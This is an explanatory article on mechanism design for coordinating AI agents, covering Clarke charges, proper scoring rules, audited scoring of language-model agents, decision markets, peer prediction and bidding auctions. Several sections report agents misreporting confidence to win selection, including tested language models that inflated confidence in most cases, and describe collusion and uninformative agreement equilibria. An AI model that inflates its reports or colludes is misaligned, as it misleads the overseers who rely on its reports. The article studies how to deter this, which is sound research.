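Clarke's charges no longer make the watch-time agent honest. If it reveals that B will earn no likes, A wins, and the agent pays 7 and keeps 3. If it claims that B will earn 6 likes, B wins, and the agent pays 2 and keeps 5. So it makes the false claim, and the platform gets 7 instead of 11. Groves's proof assumed that an agent can't influence the others' reported values, but here the watch-time agent supplies one of them.

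Different charges wouldn't help. The watch-time agent's preferences don't depend on whether B earns 6 likes or none, so it will let B's likes decide which video wins only if it is indifferent between A and B. The arbitrator could make it indifferent by charging exactly 3 more for A than for B. But suppose A might be worth either 10 or 11 to the agent, and only the agent knows which. If A were worth 11, the extra charge would have to be 4, but the agent would claim to value A at 10, pay only 3 extra and prefer A regardless of B's likes.

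*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999; published 2001) proves a general version of this. No truthful mechanism always picks the best option if an agent has information that matters to the decision and affects another agent's value but not its own. This holds even for the weak form of truthfulness and even if an outsider covers any deficit. The same problem arises in nearly all cases where an agent's information has several dimensions and affects others. In one of the paper's examples, making the effect on others very small doesn't restore full efficiency, although the theorem doesn't imply that the loss is large. An efficient mechanism can exist if each agent's information is a single number and any change in that number that makes an option better for the agent also makes it better for the group as a whole.

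In 2004, the economist Claudio Mezzetti proposed getting around the impossibility by choosing the option first and settling the payments after seeing the results. In the example, the platform would give the watch-time agent a payment equal to the number of likes the video actually earned, minus a baseline of 8.

| Video shown | If B earns 6 likes | If B earns none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 1 − 8 = 3 | 10 + 1 − 8 = 3 |
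| B | 7 + 6 − 8 = 5 | 7 + 0 − 8 = −1 |
| C | 2 + 8 − 8 = 2 | 2 + 8 − 8 = 2 |

The agent now prefers B exactly when the platform does. In Mezzetti's version, the agents report their own results in a second round. The like agent's second report affects only the watch-time agent's payment, so the like agent has no reason to lie, but no reason to be careful either. A platform can avoid this weakness by counting the likes itself, but it would still have to wait for any results that take months to appear.

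Another solution is to use correlated information. If two agents study the same viewers, the arbitrator can check each report against the other. Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) use this approach in a two-stage mechanism for assigning buyers to sellers, where each buyer has a private signal about conditions that affect everyone. The buyers' shared uncertainty rules out applying VCG from the start, so the first stage uses the correlation to deal with that uncertainty.

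### Decisions that arrive over time

When one decision affects later ones, a charge has to account for everything that follows. In the earlier example, the platform could show video E, worth 8 for watch time and 7 for likes, or a trailer followed by A, B or C. Without the watch-time agent, the like agent would choose the trailer and then C, for a total of 8. The like agent gets 1 point less from E, so the watch-time agent pays 1 and keeps 7. The trailer would leave the watch-time agent with only 3 if followed by A, or 5 if followed by B, so that agent has no reason to steer the platform away from E.

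These charges work only if the forecasts behind them are right. Payments remove the incentive to lie but not the illusion of control, so agents trained with Q-learning would still overvalue the trailer. Ng and colleagues extend VCG payments to agents that learn while they act. These agents can use different learning methods and plan over different periods.

Another difficulty is that Groves's proof requires the arbitrator to find the option with the highest reported total. With thousands of interacting decisions, the arbitrator may find only a good option, and an agent might then gain from a false report that leads the search to a better one.

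In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a neural network that gives task owners no reason to lie, even when its decisions aren't optimal. Tasks arrive one at a time, like electric cars at a charging station, and the network accepts or rejects each one before seeing the next. Each owner reports the task's value, duration and resource needs, and may lie about all three.

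The network's structure guarantees that reporting a higher value never lowers a task's chance of being accepted, and that reporting a longer duration or greater needs never raises it. The owner of an accepted task pays the lowest reported value at which the network would have accepted it. If this threshold is 12, an owner whose task is worth 20 pays 12 whether it reports 20 or 50. An owner whose task is worth 10 could get it accepted by reporting 15, but would pay 12 and lose 2. Overstating the duration can only raise the threshold, and understating it leaves the task unfinished.

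The guarantee holds for any setting of the network's parameters, so training can't break it. But rounding errors could break it by giving a longer task a slightly lower threshold than a shorter one. To prevent this, the researchers compute a proven upper bound on each threshold and add a tiny amount that grows with the task's duration and needs.

The network was tested on simulated tasks where the right decision depends on which resources are busy. For example, a low-value task needs one resource, and a valuable task needs the same resource plus a partner resource. Accepting the low-value task does little harm while the partner is busy, but may block a valuable task when the partner is free. With two such pairs, the network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the total value, compared with 93.8% for an earlier truthful learner that used a linear rule and 89.0% for first come, first served.

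The advantage depended on the problem. In a simpler test with a single resource, the network reached 91.2%, while a different truthful network reached 94.6%. Training took about six and a half hours for the test with two pairs. Copying the decisions of a hand-written rule took 261 seconds and reached 97.5%. The rule didn't have to be truthful, because the network's structure and the payments guarantee truthfulness.

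Roberts's theorem doesn't restrict this network to weighted sums, because each owner cares only about whether its own task gets done. The video agents care about which of three videos wins, so a single threshold can't capture their preferences. The method would be better suited to decisions such as whether a platform should give an agent's job computing time.

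## How can forecasts be kept honest when they decide who is chosen?

A platform can check some reports against what happens next. If the like agent gives a viewer a 70% chance of liking B, the platform can show B and see whether the viewer likes it. It can then pay the agent according to a *proper scoring rule*, a payment whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. The best-known one is the Brier score, which in one common form is

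*S* = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

Here *r* is the reported probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent whose true belief is *q* expects a score of

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r* equals *q*. An agent with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.79 if it reports honestly and 0.75 if it reports 0.9.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between *r* and *y*, the same agent would expect 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from claiming to be certain.

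### Small lies near a cutoff

A proper score makes honesty an agent's best choice only if the agent has no other stake in what it reports, as *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) points out. Suppose a platform uses an agent's answer only if the agent reports at least a 0.60 chance that it is right, and being chosen is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale as the score. An agent that believes the chance is 0.55 can report 0.60 instead. This lowers its expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025, but gains it 0.04 from being chosen.

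If the platform multiplies the score by a weight η, a lie of size *d* that wins a benefit *b* pays whenever

*b* > η*d*²

With η at 1, every agent with a belief between 0.40 and 0.60 gains by claiming 0.60. Raising η to 17 would deter the agent at 0.55, because the penalty for its lie would be 0.0425. But an agent at 0.59 would face a penalty of only 0.0017 and would still lie. Zhou and colleagues prove that no finite weight solves the problem. An agent gets the full benefit of crossing the cutoff however small its lie, while the penalty shrinks with the square of the lie.

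The watch-time agent in the running example can exploit the same gap. Suppose the platform could measure the watch time of all three videos and subtracted the squared error of each forecast from the agent's reward. Reporting 10, 0 and 0 would then carry a penalty of 7² + 2² = 53, far more than the 3 points the agent gains by getting A instead of B. But if the agent reported 11, 6 and 2, A and B would tie at 12 and the penalty would be only 2. If ties go to A, the agent would end up with 10 − 2 = 8 points, instead of the 7 it would get by reporting truthfully. Scoring makes the lie much smaller, but the platform still shows the wrong video.

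### Cancelling the benefit

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate it. Boutilier's solution is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. If a ceremony in the hall is worth $50 to the forecaster, the mayor deducts $50 if the ceremony is held there. The forecaster's total gain then depends only on the score, not on the location.

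Boutilier proves that, when the mayor knows the forecaster's benefit, a payment makes honesty strictly best if and only if it equals a strictly proper score minus that benefit. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the mayor will use the forecast, as long as it can check afterwards which decision the mayor took.

In the running example, the platform would deduct the minutes it measured. An honest watch-time agent would get 7 − 7 = 0, and one that reported 11, 6 and 2 would get 10 − 10 − 2 = −2.

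An outside expert may refuse such terms, since the deduction can leave it worse off than if it had stayed silent. The decision maker may have to add a subsidy as large as the difference between the expert's best and worst outcomes to guarantee that the expert never loses by taking part. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's. With several self-interested experts, the subsidy generally grows in proportion to their number. An owner who trains the agents doesn't need the subsidy, because the owner can lower their rewards without their consent.

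Knowing the benefit is harder. If the platform underestimates it by 0.01, the remaining 0.01 makes lies of up to 0.1 worthwhile under the Brier score. Boutilier shows that the damage is limited, because a lie matters only if it changes the decision, and small lies do that only near a cutoff, where the decision maker is almost indifferent. The decision maker can also use a score that penalises errors most heavily around the cutoffs where a wrong decision would do the most harm.

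Another approach is to make the decision partly random, so that an agent's chance of selection rises gradually with its report instead of jumping at a cutoff. A strong enough reward for accuracy can then outweigh the temptation to exaggerate, but the decision maker sometimes has to pick an option that it knows is worse.

### Adding audits and a Clarke charge

Zhou and colleagues combined Boutilier's idea with the Clarke charge, which makes an agent pay for the loss it causes the others. Their *Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism* is for systems in which several language-model agents each prepare an answer, state how likely it is to be useful, and compete for a few slots. On top of any benefit from selection, each agent receives

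−*G* − *P* + (*z*/ε) · (*xy* + η*S*)

- *G* is the agent's benefit from selection, which the platform cancels as in Boutilier's rule.
- *P* is the Clarke charge, which the platform computes from the other agents' reports.
- *z* is 1 if the platform audits the answer and 0 otherwise. It audits each answer with probability ε, whether or not it selected that answer. Dividing by ε makes up for the answers it skips, so at an audit rate of 0.3 an audited agent gets 3.33 times the normal amount.
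- *xy* is the value of the agent's slot if the audit finds the answer useful, and zero if it doesn't or if the agent has no slot.
- η*S* is the weighted Brier score.

Suppose there is one slot with a value of 1. An agent believes 0.55, its rival honestly reports 0.60, and the agent wins ties. Selection is again worth 0.04, and η is 1. The agent's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Rule | Reports 0.55 | Reports 0.60 | Gain from lying |
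|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.7525 | 0.7900 | +0.0375 |
| Boutilier's rule | 0.7525 | 0.7500 | −0.0025 |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.7525 | 0.7000 | −0.0525 |

Under the new rule, the agent wins a slot by lying and expects to earn 0.55 from it, but must pay 0.60 for displacing its rival. It therefore expects to lose 0.05, in addition to the 0.0025 it loses in score.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an agent maximises its expected payoff only by reporting honestly, whatever the other agents report. Under the Brier score, a lie of size *d* lowers that payoff by at least η*d*². They first show that, once the platform has cancelled the benefit, the Clarke charge and the slot's value give the agent the same interest in the selection as the platform, so an honest report leads to the selection that is best for the agent. They then show that the honest report has the highest expected score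 of all the reports that lead to that selection.

The second part matters because the Clarke charge alone doesn't require precise reports. In one simulated case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 did equally well with any report from 0.01 to 0.360 until the score was added.

Boutilier's rule is already truthful, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their extra terms increase what an agent loses by misreporting to change the selection. This should help with agents that only roughly estimate what each report would earn them.

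### What six language-model agents reported

Zhou and colleagues tested these rules on 200 web-search questions with six agents. Two agents used Qwen3-8B, two used Qwen3-4B and two used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The platform selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's documents and initial confidence, then asked the model to report its confidence again under various rewards. In some tests, the model could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report but didn't identify the best one.

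| Reward | Calculator | Average distance from initial belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | No | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and Brier score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection and Brier score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Boutilier's rule | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The last column covers agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. Without the Brier score, their stated confidence rose on average 0.218 more than it did when they were simply asked again. Adding the score cut this difference to 0.070, but about half of these agents still claimed enough confidence to cross the cutoff.

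This was a hard test for scoring alone. Selection was worth 1 and the score had a weight of 1, so almost any lie that won a slot left the model better off. The models passed up many of these lies without the calculator, but they crossed the cutoff more often when they had it, presumably because they could see that lying would benefit them. With the calculator, they were almost perfectly honest under the two rules that cancel this benefit. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test those two rules without the calculator, so it is unclear whether the models would have worked out for themselves that honesty was best.

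Boutilier's simpler rule led to exactly the selection that the agents' beliefs called for on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.5% for the newer rule, Audited Pivot Scoring. Audited Pivot Scoring did better in simulations where a program chose the reports using slightly wrong payoff estimates. In one of these, reporting errors changed the selection 11.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% under Boutilier's rule. Boutilier's rule came close to matching this only when the score had about eight times the weight, which multiplies the variance that audits add to the score payments by 64.

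Further simulations, in which a program chose the report that maximised each agent's reward, showed how much honesty can improve the whole system's results. On the search questions, the final document list scored 0.328 for quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, with scoring alone and 0.452 with Audited Pivot Scoring. Using the agents' true beliefs gave 0.453. In a second task, six specialist agents diagnosed faults in 50 databases and competed to have two of their diagnoses passed on. The success rate was 62.7% with scoring alone and 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring. Boutilier's rule led to the same selections as Audited Pivot Scoring in this task.

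However, honest and accurate probabilities don't always help the platform choose. When the search agents first revised their beliefs together, the average squared error of those beliefs fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the document list also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. As an extreme example, if 30% of all answers are useful and every agent reports 0.30 for each one, the forecasts are right on average but the platform can't use them to tell the answers apart.

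### Wrong benefits, rare audits and collusion

Both rules become much less accurate if the platform misjudges the benefit of selection. In a simulation where the true benefit was 5% higher or lower than the platform assumed, Audited Pivot Scoring produced the right selection 46.5% of the time and Boutilier's rule about 15%. Both were right 100% of the time when the assumed benefit was exact.

The threshold formula helps explain the difference. Selection was worth 1, so if the platform underestimates that benefit by 5%, agents still gain 0.05 from being selected. Under Boutilier's rule, this gain makes lies of up to 0.22 worthwhile. In the one-slot example, the Clarke charge reduces that limit to about 0.05. If the platform instead overestimates the benefit, agents lose by being selected, so they understate their confidence to avoid it.

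Rare audits cause a different problem. They make payments erratic, even though the expected payments stay the same. When the platform audited one answer in ten, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high as with full auditing on the search task and 30.1 times as high on the database task. In more than half the rounds, the platform audited nobody. Zhou and colleagues kept the reports fixed in this test, so it doesn't show how agents that learn from noisy payments would behave.

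The theorem also doesn't cover collusion. In the one-slot example, when both agents are honest, the rival wins and pays a Clarke charge of 0.55. If the losing agent reports 0.35 instead, it loses 0.04 in score but lowers the winner's charge by 0.20, so the two have 0.16 to share. The theorem doesn't apply, either, to agents that tailor their answers to the audit, care about later rounds, or gain something from selection that the platform doesn't know about.

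### When nobody sees what the other option would have done

Zhou and colleagues could audit answers the platform hadn't selected, because those answers already existed. A video platform can't audit forecasts for videos it never showed, so the watch-time agent's report of 10, 0, 0 would earn a perfect score for being accurate about A.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999 for choices of this kind. Experts forecast what would happen under each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the market pays only for forecasts about that option. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that even experts with no stake in the decision may lie in such a market.

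Othman and Sandholm give an example in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. Under the Brier score, an honest expert expects a score of 0.75, because the decision maker takes the first option. If the expert claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second. The expert then expects a higher score, 0.8125, because the second option's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies if a single expert provides the forecasts and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

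*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes another reason to lie. A company is choosing whether to invest in solar or wind power. A market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

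Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The market then divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If every question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

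Suppose the video platform has cancelled the watch-time agent's benefit, and shows the video with the highest reported total 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time. If the agent reports 10, 0, 0, the platform shows B in one case out of 100, and the agent then loses 7²/0.01, or 4,900 points, for its error of 7. Across all cases, the agent loses an average of 53 points for the lie, the same as if the platform could check every forecast. When both agents are honest, the random choices lower the platform's average total only from 13 to 12.95.

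Random choice lowers the average value much more when one of the options is terrible. Showing video F, which is worth −100, 1% of the time would lower the average by more than one point. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and notes that using very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data.

The decision maker can avoid random choices by asking for a recommendation instead of forecasts. Chen and colleagues show that a suitable payment can get a single expert to name the best option for any decision maker who maximises expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer's related 2020 proposal lets the expert choose the action and pays it in proportion to the resulting value. If the platform cancelled the watch-time agent's own benefit and paid it a tenth of the total, the agent would get 1.3 for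 B and 1.1 for A. But the agent would have to know how many likes each video would earn, and the platform would have to measure its global objective.

Hudson's own solution is to use two competing forecasters and reward each by the difference between its score and the other's. In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose one forecaster gives the first option a 20% chance while the other honestly says 50%. The decision maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option and takes the first one. The dishonest forecaster's expected score is then 0.09 lower than the honest one's, so its expected reward is −0.09 and the honest one's is +0.09. Steering the decision toward a more predictable option doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally and the increases cancel out.

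Hudson proves that, in equilibrium, the decision maker always takes the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about the other options. In a toy environment, training models on this competitive reward made them more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and neither can have a stake in the decision. A video platform would therefore need a second watch-time forecaster with equally good data, and would still have to cancel both forecasters' stake in minutes watched.

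Agents can also learn from decision market scores. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision and learned from these scores to solve the problem together. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, Boutilier's compensation and competitive scoring as interchangeable parts of a larger design. It adds the option of scoring forecasts against a substitute outcome that the decision can't affect.

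### Reports that nobody can check

Some reports concern things the platform never observes, such as whether a viewer was glad to have spent an hour on the app. In *peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, the platform asks several agents the same question and rewards each according to how its answer compares with the others'.

Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, explain this with two agents that label pictures as cats or tigers. Both animals are equally common, and each agent sees the right one 90% of the time. Each agent gets 1 point if the labels match and loses 1 if they don't, and looking at a picture costs 0.1. An agent that sees a cat knows that the other has also seen a cat with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If the other agent is honest, it can expect these payoffs:

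- 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54 for looking and reporting honestly
- 0 for guessing without looking
- 0.18 − 0.82 − 0.1 = −0.74 for looking and reporting the opposite

Honesty is an agent's best strategy only while the other agent is honest too. If both always say "cat", they always agree and get 1 point each without looking at anything. Neither gains by changing its answer, so this is an equilibrium. The agents get almost twice as many points this way as they would by being honest, but the platform learns nothing from their answers.

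Later designs compare answers across many questions to make such equilibria less attractive. In a simple version, the platform sets the payment to the rate at which two agents' answers match on the same picture, minus the rate at which they match on different pictures. Two agents that always say "cat" then get 1 − 1 = 0, and honest agents get 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 before costs. Han and colleagues credit Shnayder and colleagues (2016) with a mechanism in which agents earn no more in any other equilibrium than in the honest one. Agents that consistently swap the two labels would still earn as much as honest ones, and no peer-prediction method can rule this out without prior information about how the answers are distributed.

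Peer prediction is also cheaper when the platform knows how accurate the agents are. In the picture example, a payment of plus or minus 5/32 is just enough to cover the cost of looking. But if the agents are only 80% accurate, an honest agent expects to earn about 0.056, less than the 0.1 it spends on looking. The larger payment of plus or minus 1 works for any shared accuracy from about 66% to 100%, so paying more protects the platform if it misjudges their accuracy.

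Han and colleagues designed an adaptive mechanism that starts with this insurance and gradually reduces it. In a warm-up phase, the platform buys the true labels from an outside expert and pays agents for matching them. It uses the agents' reports to estimate how often they agree, then switches to peer prediction with payments large enough to allow for errors in the estimate. As more reports come in, the estimate improves and the payments fall.

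With high probability, honesty is every agent's best choice in every round, provided the others are honest. With *N* agents and *T* rounds, the total overpayment grows roughly in proportion to *N*√*T*, so 100 times as many rounds lead to only about 10 times the overpayment. Han and colleagues prove that no mechanism with the same guarantee can do substantially better.

Simulations tested the design in 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, with three agents that were 68%, 70% and 72% accurate. Honesty paid best every time the payments changed. The simulated agents were always honest, though, so the runs tested the payments but not whether learning agents would respond to them. The theory also assumes that agents care only about the current round. An agent that planned ahead might distort its early reports to raise its later payments, and one with a stake in what the platform shows might lie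 to influence it.

The warm-up phase in these runs lasted about 100,000 rounds, each with a true label. The researchers suggest that their settings were more cautious than necessary. But a platform that used questionnaires as its source of truth and got responses as rarely as Kuaishou does would need more than a billion views to collect 100,000 responses.

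## What happens when agents bid for control?

Reporting a value or forecast for every option is demanding when a platform has thousands of videos. The platform could instead ask each agent to name the video it would show and submit a bid, then show the highest bidder's video. Agents can compete this way even if they don't understand each other's actions, and engineers can easily add or remove an agent. But the arbitrator then has only one number, the bid, to judge how strongly each agent prefers its favourite to the alternatives.

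### The agent with the most to lose

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed such a scheme for robots that pursue several goals at once. Each agent uses Q-learning to find the action that best serves its own reward. It also learns a weight, *W*, for each state, which measures how much it loses when the arbitrator obeys another agent. The arbitrator obeys the agent with the highest weight, and every other agent then moves its weight toward

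(value it expected from its own action) − (reward it got + γ · value of the state that followed)

An agent can learn this weight without knowing what the others did or why. The leader's weight stays fixed. As Humphrys explains in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)*, an agent loses nothing when the arbitrator chooses its action, so updates would pull the leader's weight toward zero until another agent took over, and the lead would keep changing forever. But if an agent starts with too high a weight, the other agents may never challenge it, so all the weights start at zero or below.

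An example in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) shows why losses can be a better guide than values. One action is worth 1.1 to the first agent and 0 to the second, and another is worth 1 and 0.9 respectively. If the agent with the highest value wins, the first agent gets its favourite and the total is 1.1. But the first agent would lose only 0.1 by giving way, while the second would lose 0.9. W-learning therefore gives control to the second agent, and the total is 1.9.

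Humphrys tested several methods on a simulated house robot that cleaned up dirt, put out fires, followed strangers, avoided the family and returned to its plug to recharge.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single learner | 6.3 |
| Hand-written list of priorities | 8.6 |
| Arbitrator trained on the robot's score | 13.6 |
| W-learning, each agent sees part of the state | 13.4 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full state | 14.9 |
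| Agent with the highest value wins | 15.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.2 |

In the negotiated version, agents calculate their losses directly from their Q-values instead of learning them from experience. This is possible when all the agents choose from the same set of actions. Humphrys also described an arbitrator that adds up the agents' values, but didn't test it.

Agents in W-learning cannot exaggerate, because a formula sets their weights. But an agent with larger rewards loses more when another agent is in control, so it wins control more often. Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best, to find reward sizes that gave the robot a high score. The agents never saw the global objective, but the search used it to set how much influence each agent had.

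### Buying and selling the right to act

When agents choose their own bids, something has to stop them from bidding too much, and one idea is to make them pay each other. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces this idea to John Holland's 1985 *bucket brigade*, in which agents bid for the right to change the current state and the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. An agent that leads the system into a promising state can therefore earn money before any reward arrives. In 1996, Eric Baum observed that an agent's best bid should equal the Q-value of its action. His system, Hayek, also added new agents and removed those that had run out of money.

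Chang and colleagues knew of no proof that these systems maximise a global objective, so they designed one for which they could prove that the best overall policy is an equilibrium. In their *cloned Vickrey society*, each agent stands for one action and has a duplicate. The agents hold an auction in every state. The winner performs its action and in effect sells the resulting state to the next winner. Its payoff is

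*U* = *r* + γ · (highest bid in the next state) − (second-highest bid in this state)

where *r* is the immediate reward from the environment. The losers get nothing.

In the earlier trailer example, the platform can show video E, worth 15 in total, or a trailer worth nothing followed by A, B or C. Suppose each video and the trailer has its own agent, the reward for showing an item is its total value, and γ is 1. After the trailer, the agents for A, B and C bid 11, 13 and 10, so B wins. The trailer agent can therefore sell its state for 13, so it bids 13 in the first auction. E's agent bids 15 and wins, which is the best outcome in total value.

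Bidding the true Q-value is an equilibrium because winning is worth exactly that amount to an agent if all the others bid theirs. For example, the trailer agent receives its own reward of 0 plus the 13 that B's agent bids. The winner pays the second-highest bid, as in Vickrey's auction, so an agent can't do better than bid what winning is worth to it. If the number of steps is limited, the same reasoning applies backwards from the last auction, and honest bidding is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly removing bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

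Without duplicates, B's agent could bid 100 and pay only A's bid of 11. The trailer agent would then expect to sell its state for 100 and would outbid E, leaving the platform with 13 instead of 15. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Duplicates make overbidding costly. In the experiments, both copies used the same bidding network, so a copy that bid 100 would usually face another bid close to 100 and pay far more than the 13 it could earn.

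Duplicates also help prevent bad equilibria. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins for free, and the second would have to pay 100 to beat it. A duplicate that also bid about 100 would break this equilibrium. But if the copies could bid independently, one of them bidding 100 and everyone else 0 would still be an equilibrium. Chang and colleagues tried separate networks for the copies and found little difference in overall performance.

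The experiments compared several payment rules. In the simplest test, four actions earned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and agents with duplicates learned bids closest to these values. In another, agents bid to move left or right along a row of states and earned 0.8 only at the right-hand end. Without duplicates, no payment rule led to the best policy. With duplicates, agents learned fastest when the previous winner received what the next winner paid, which was the second-highest bid. When the previous winner received the highest bid instead, bubbles formed even with duplicates, and the agent for moving left outbid the one for moving right.

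The same method learned to straighten rotated and shifted pictures of handwritten digits so that a fixed classifier could read them, and it succeeded about 93% of the time. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues tested how well the method adapts to a new task by changing only the last of three correct actions. The society of agents relearned the task 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They attribute this to separate learning signals, which let one agent change its bids without disturbing the others.

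All the money in this economy comes from a single reward. The agent for video A bids 11 only because the platform pays 11 for showing A. If the platform paid for watch time alone, the agents for A, B and C would bid 10, 7 and 2, and A would win. The auctions pass the reward back to the agents that earned it, but the platform must already have combined watch time and likes into that reward, because the auctions can't settle a conflict between them.

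### When each bidder has its own reward

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, by Guruprerana Shabadi and Kaushik Mallik, gives each agent its own reward. Its main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each cat has an agent whose goal is to get the robot to that cat before the cat wanders off. The agents bid at regular intervals, and the highest bidder steers the robot for a fixed number of steps. When a new cat appears, the system adds another copy of the same trained agent.

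The agents learn their bids along with their actions, so they could learn to bid the maximum every time. To discourage this, the system deducts a penalty of ρ per point bid from the bidder's reward. The penalty applies only to the winner under *Winner-Pays* and to every bidder under *All-Pay*. No other agent receives the deducted amount.

How much an agent should bid depends on its *control gain*:

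*G* = (its value if it controls the next interval) − (its lowest value if another agent does)

Both values include what the agent can expect after the interval ends. A cat agent has a large control gain if its cat is about to leave and the other agents would steer the robot away. If all the cats are in the same corner, its gain is small.

Shabadi and Mallik prove that under Winner-Pays, the agent with the largest control gain wins in any equilibrium without random bids, provided two conditions hold. The penalty for the highest permitted bid must exceed every agent's control gain, and the largest gain must exceed the second-largest by more than ρ. If another agent won with a bid of *b* (bids are whole numbers), its penalty ρ*b* couldn't exceed its control gain, because otherwise it would prefer to lose. The agent with the largest gain could then profitably bid *b* + 1, so the bids wouldn't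 be an equilibrium.

This proof is missing the case of tied bids, which a random draw settles. Suppose two agents have control gains of 8 and 7 and ρ is 0.7, so the conditions hold if bids may go up to 12. If both agents bid 10, each pays 7 when it wins. The first agent gets 0.5 on average from the draw and would get only 0.3 by bidding 11. The second gets zero whether it wins or loses, and would lose money by bidding 11. Neither can do better by changing its bid, so the agent with the smaller control gain can win half the time. A gap of more than 2ρ between the two largest control gains would rule out such ties.

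All-Pay has no equilibrium with fixed bids. An agent that knew it would lose would bid zero to avoid the penalty, the winner would then lower its own bid, and the loser could outbid it again. With at least three agents and clear gaps between the three largest gains, Shabadi and Mallik show that the agents bid at random in the only equilibrium. The agent with the largest gain, *G*₁, wins with probability

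1 − *G*₂/(2*G*₁)

where *G*₂ is the second-largest gain. If these gains are 8 and 7, and a third agent has nothing to gain from control, the first agent wins only about 56% of the time.

Giving control to the most urgent agent is often right in scheduling, though not always right in general. In a simplified version of the cat problem, the targets don't move and each has a deadline. If one agent would miss its deadline by losing the next interval and the others can safely wait, that agent has the largest control gain. The auction then favours the same target as the common scheduling rule of serving the job with the least time to spare.

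### Hungry cats and alien ships

The experiments used a 30-by-30 grid with eight moving cats, and two Atari games in which each enemy ship had its own agent. The score for the cats was the number of requests the robot met minus the number that expired. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Method | Cats | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Winner-Pays | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
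| Best single PPO learner | 51.8 | 359 | 3,549 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The single learner's score depended heavily on its reward. It scored between −52 and −14 when the reward was the sum of the cats' rewards, or when the reward also encouraged the robot to approach one particular cat. It scored 51.8 when the reward gave more weight to cats with less time left. This matched Winner-Pays, so only All-Pay had a clear advantage over the single learner. In Air-Raid, the single learner's results varied so much between runs that its lower average is weak evidence that it performs worse.

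Good scores don't necessarily show that bidding worked. In Assault, agents usually bid zero, so a random draw chose the winner most of the time. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that the improvement there may have come mainly from splitting the task. The bids mattered more with the cats. Without a penalty, all the agents bid too much and the score fell, and when the penalty was too high, they stopped competing.

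The settings were also outside the scope of the Winner-Pays theorem. Bids were capped at 6 and penalised at 0.1 per point, so an agent could lose at most 0.6 in one auction, while feeding a cat earned a reward of 50 and letting it leave brought a penalty of 50. Several agents with urgent cats could therefore all have reason to bid the maximum, even if their control gains were very different. The experiments show that a small penalty can be enough to produce useful bids, but they don't test the theorem's equilibrium.

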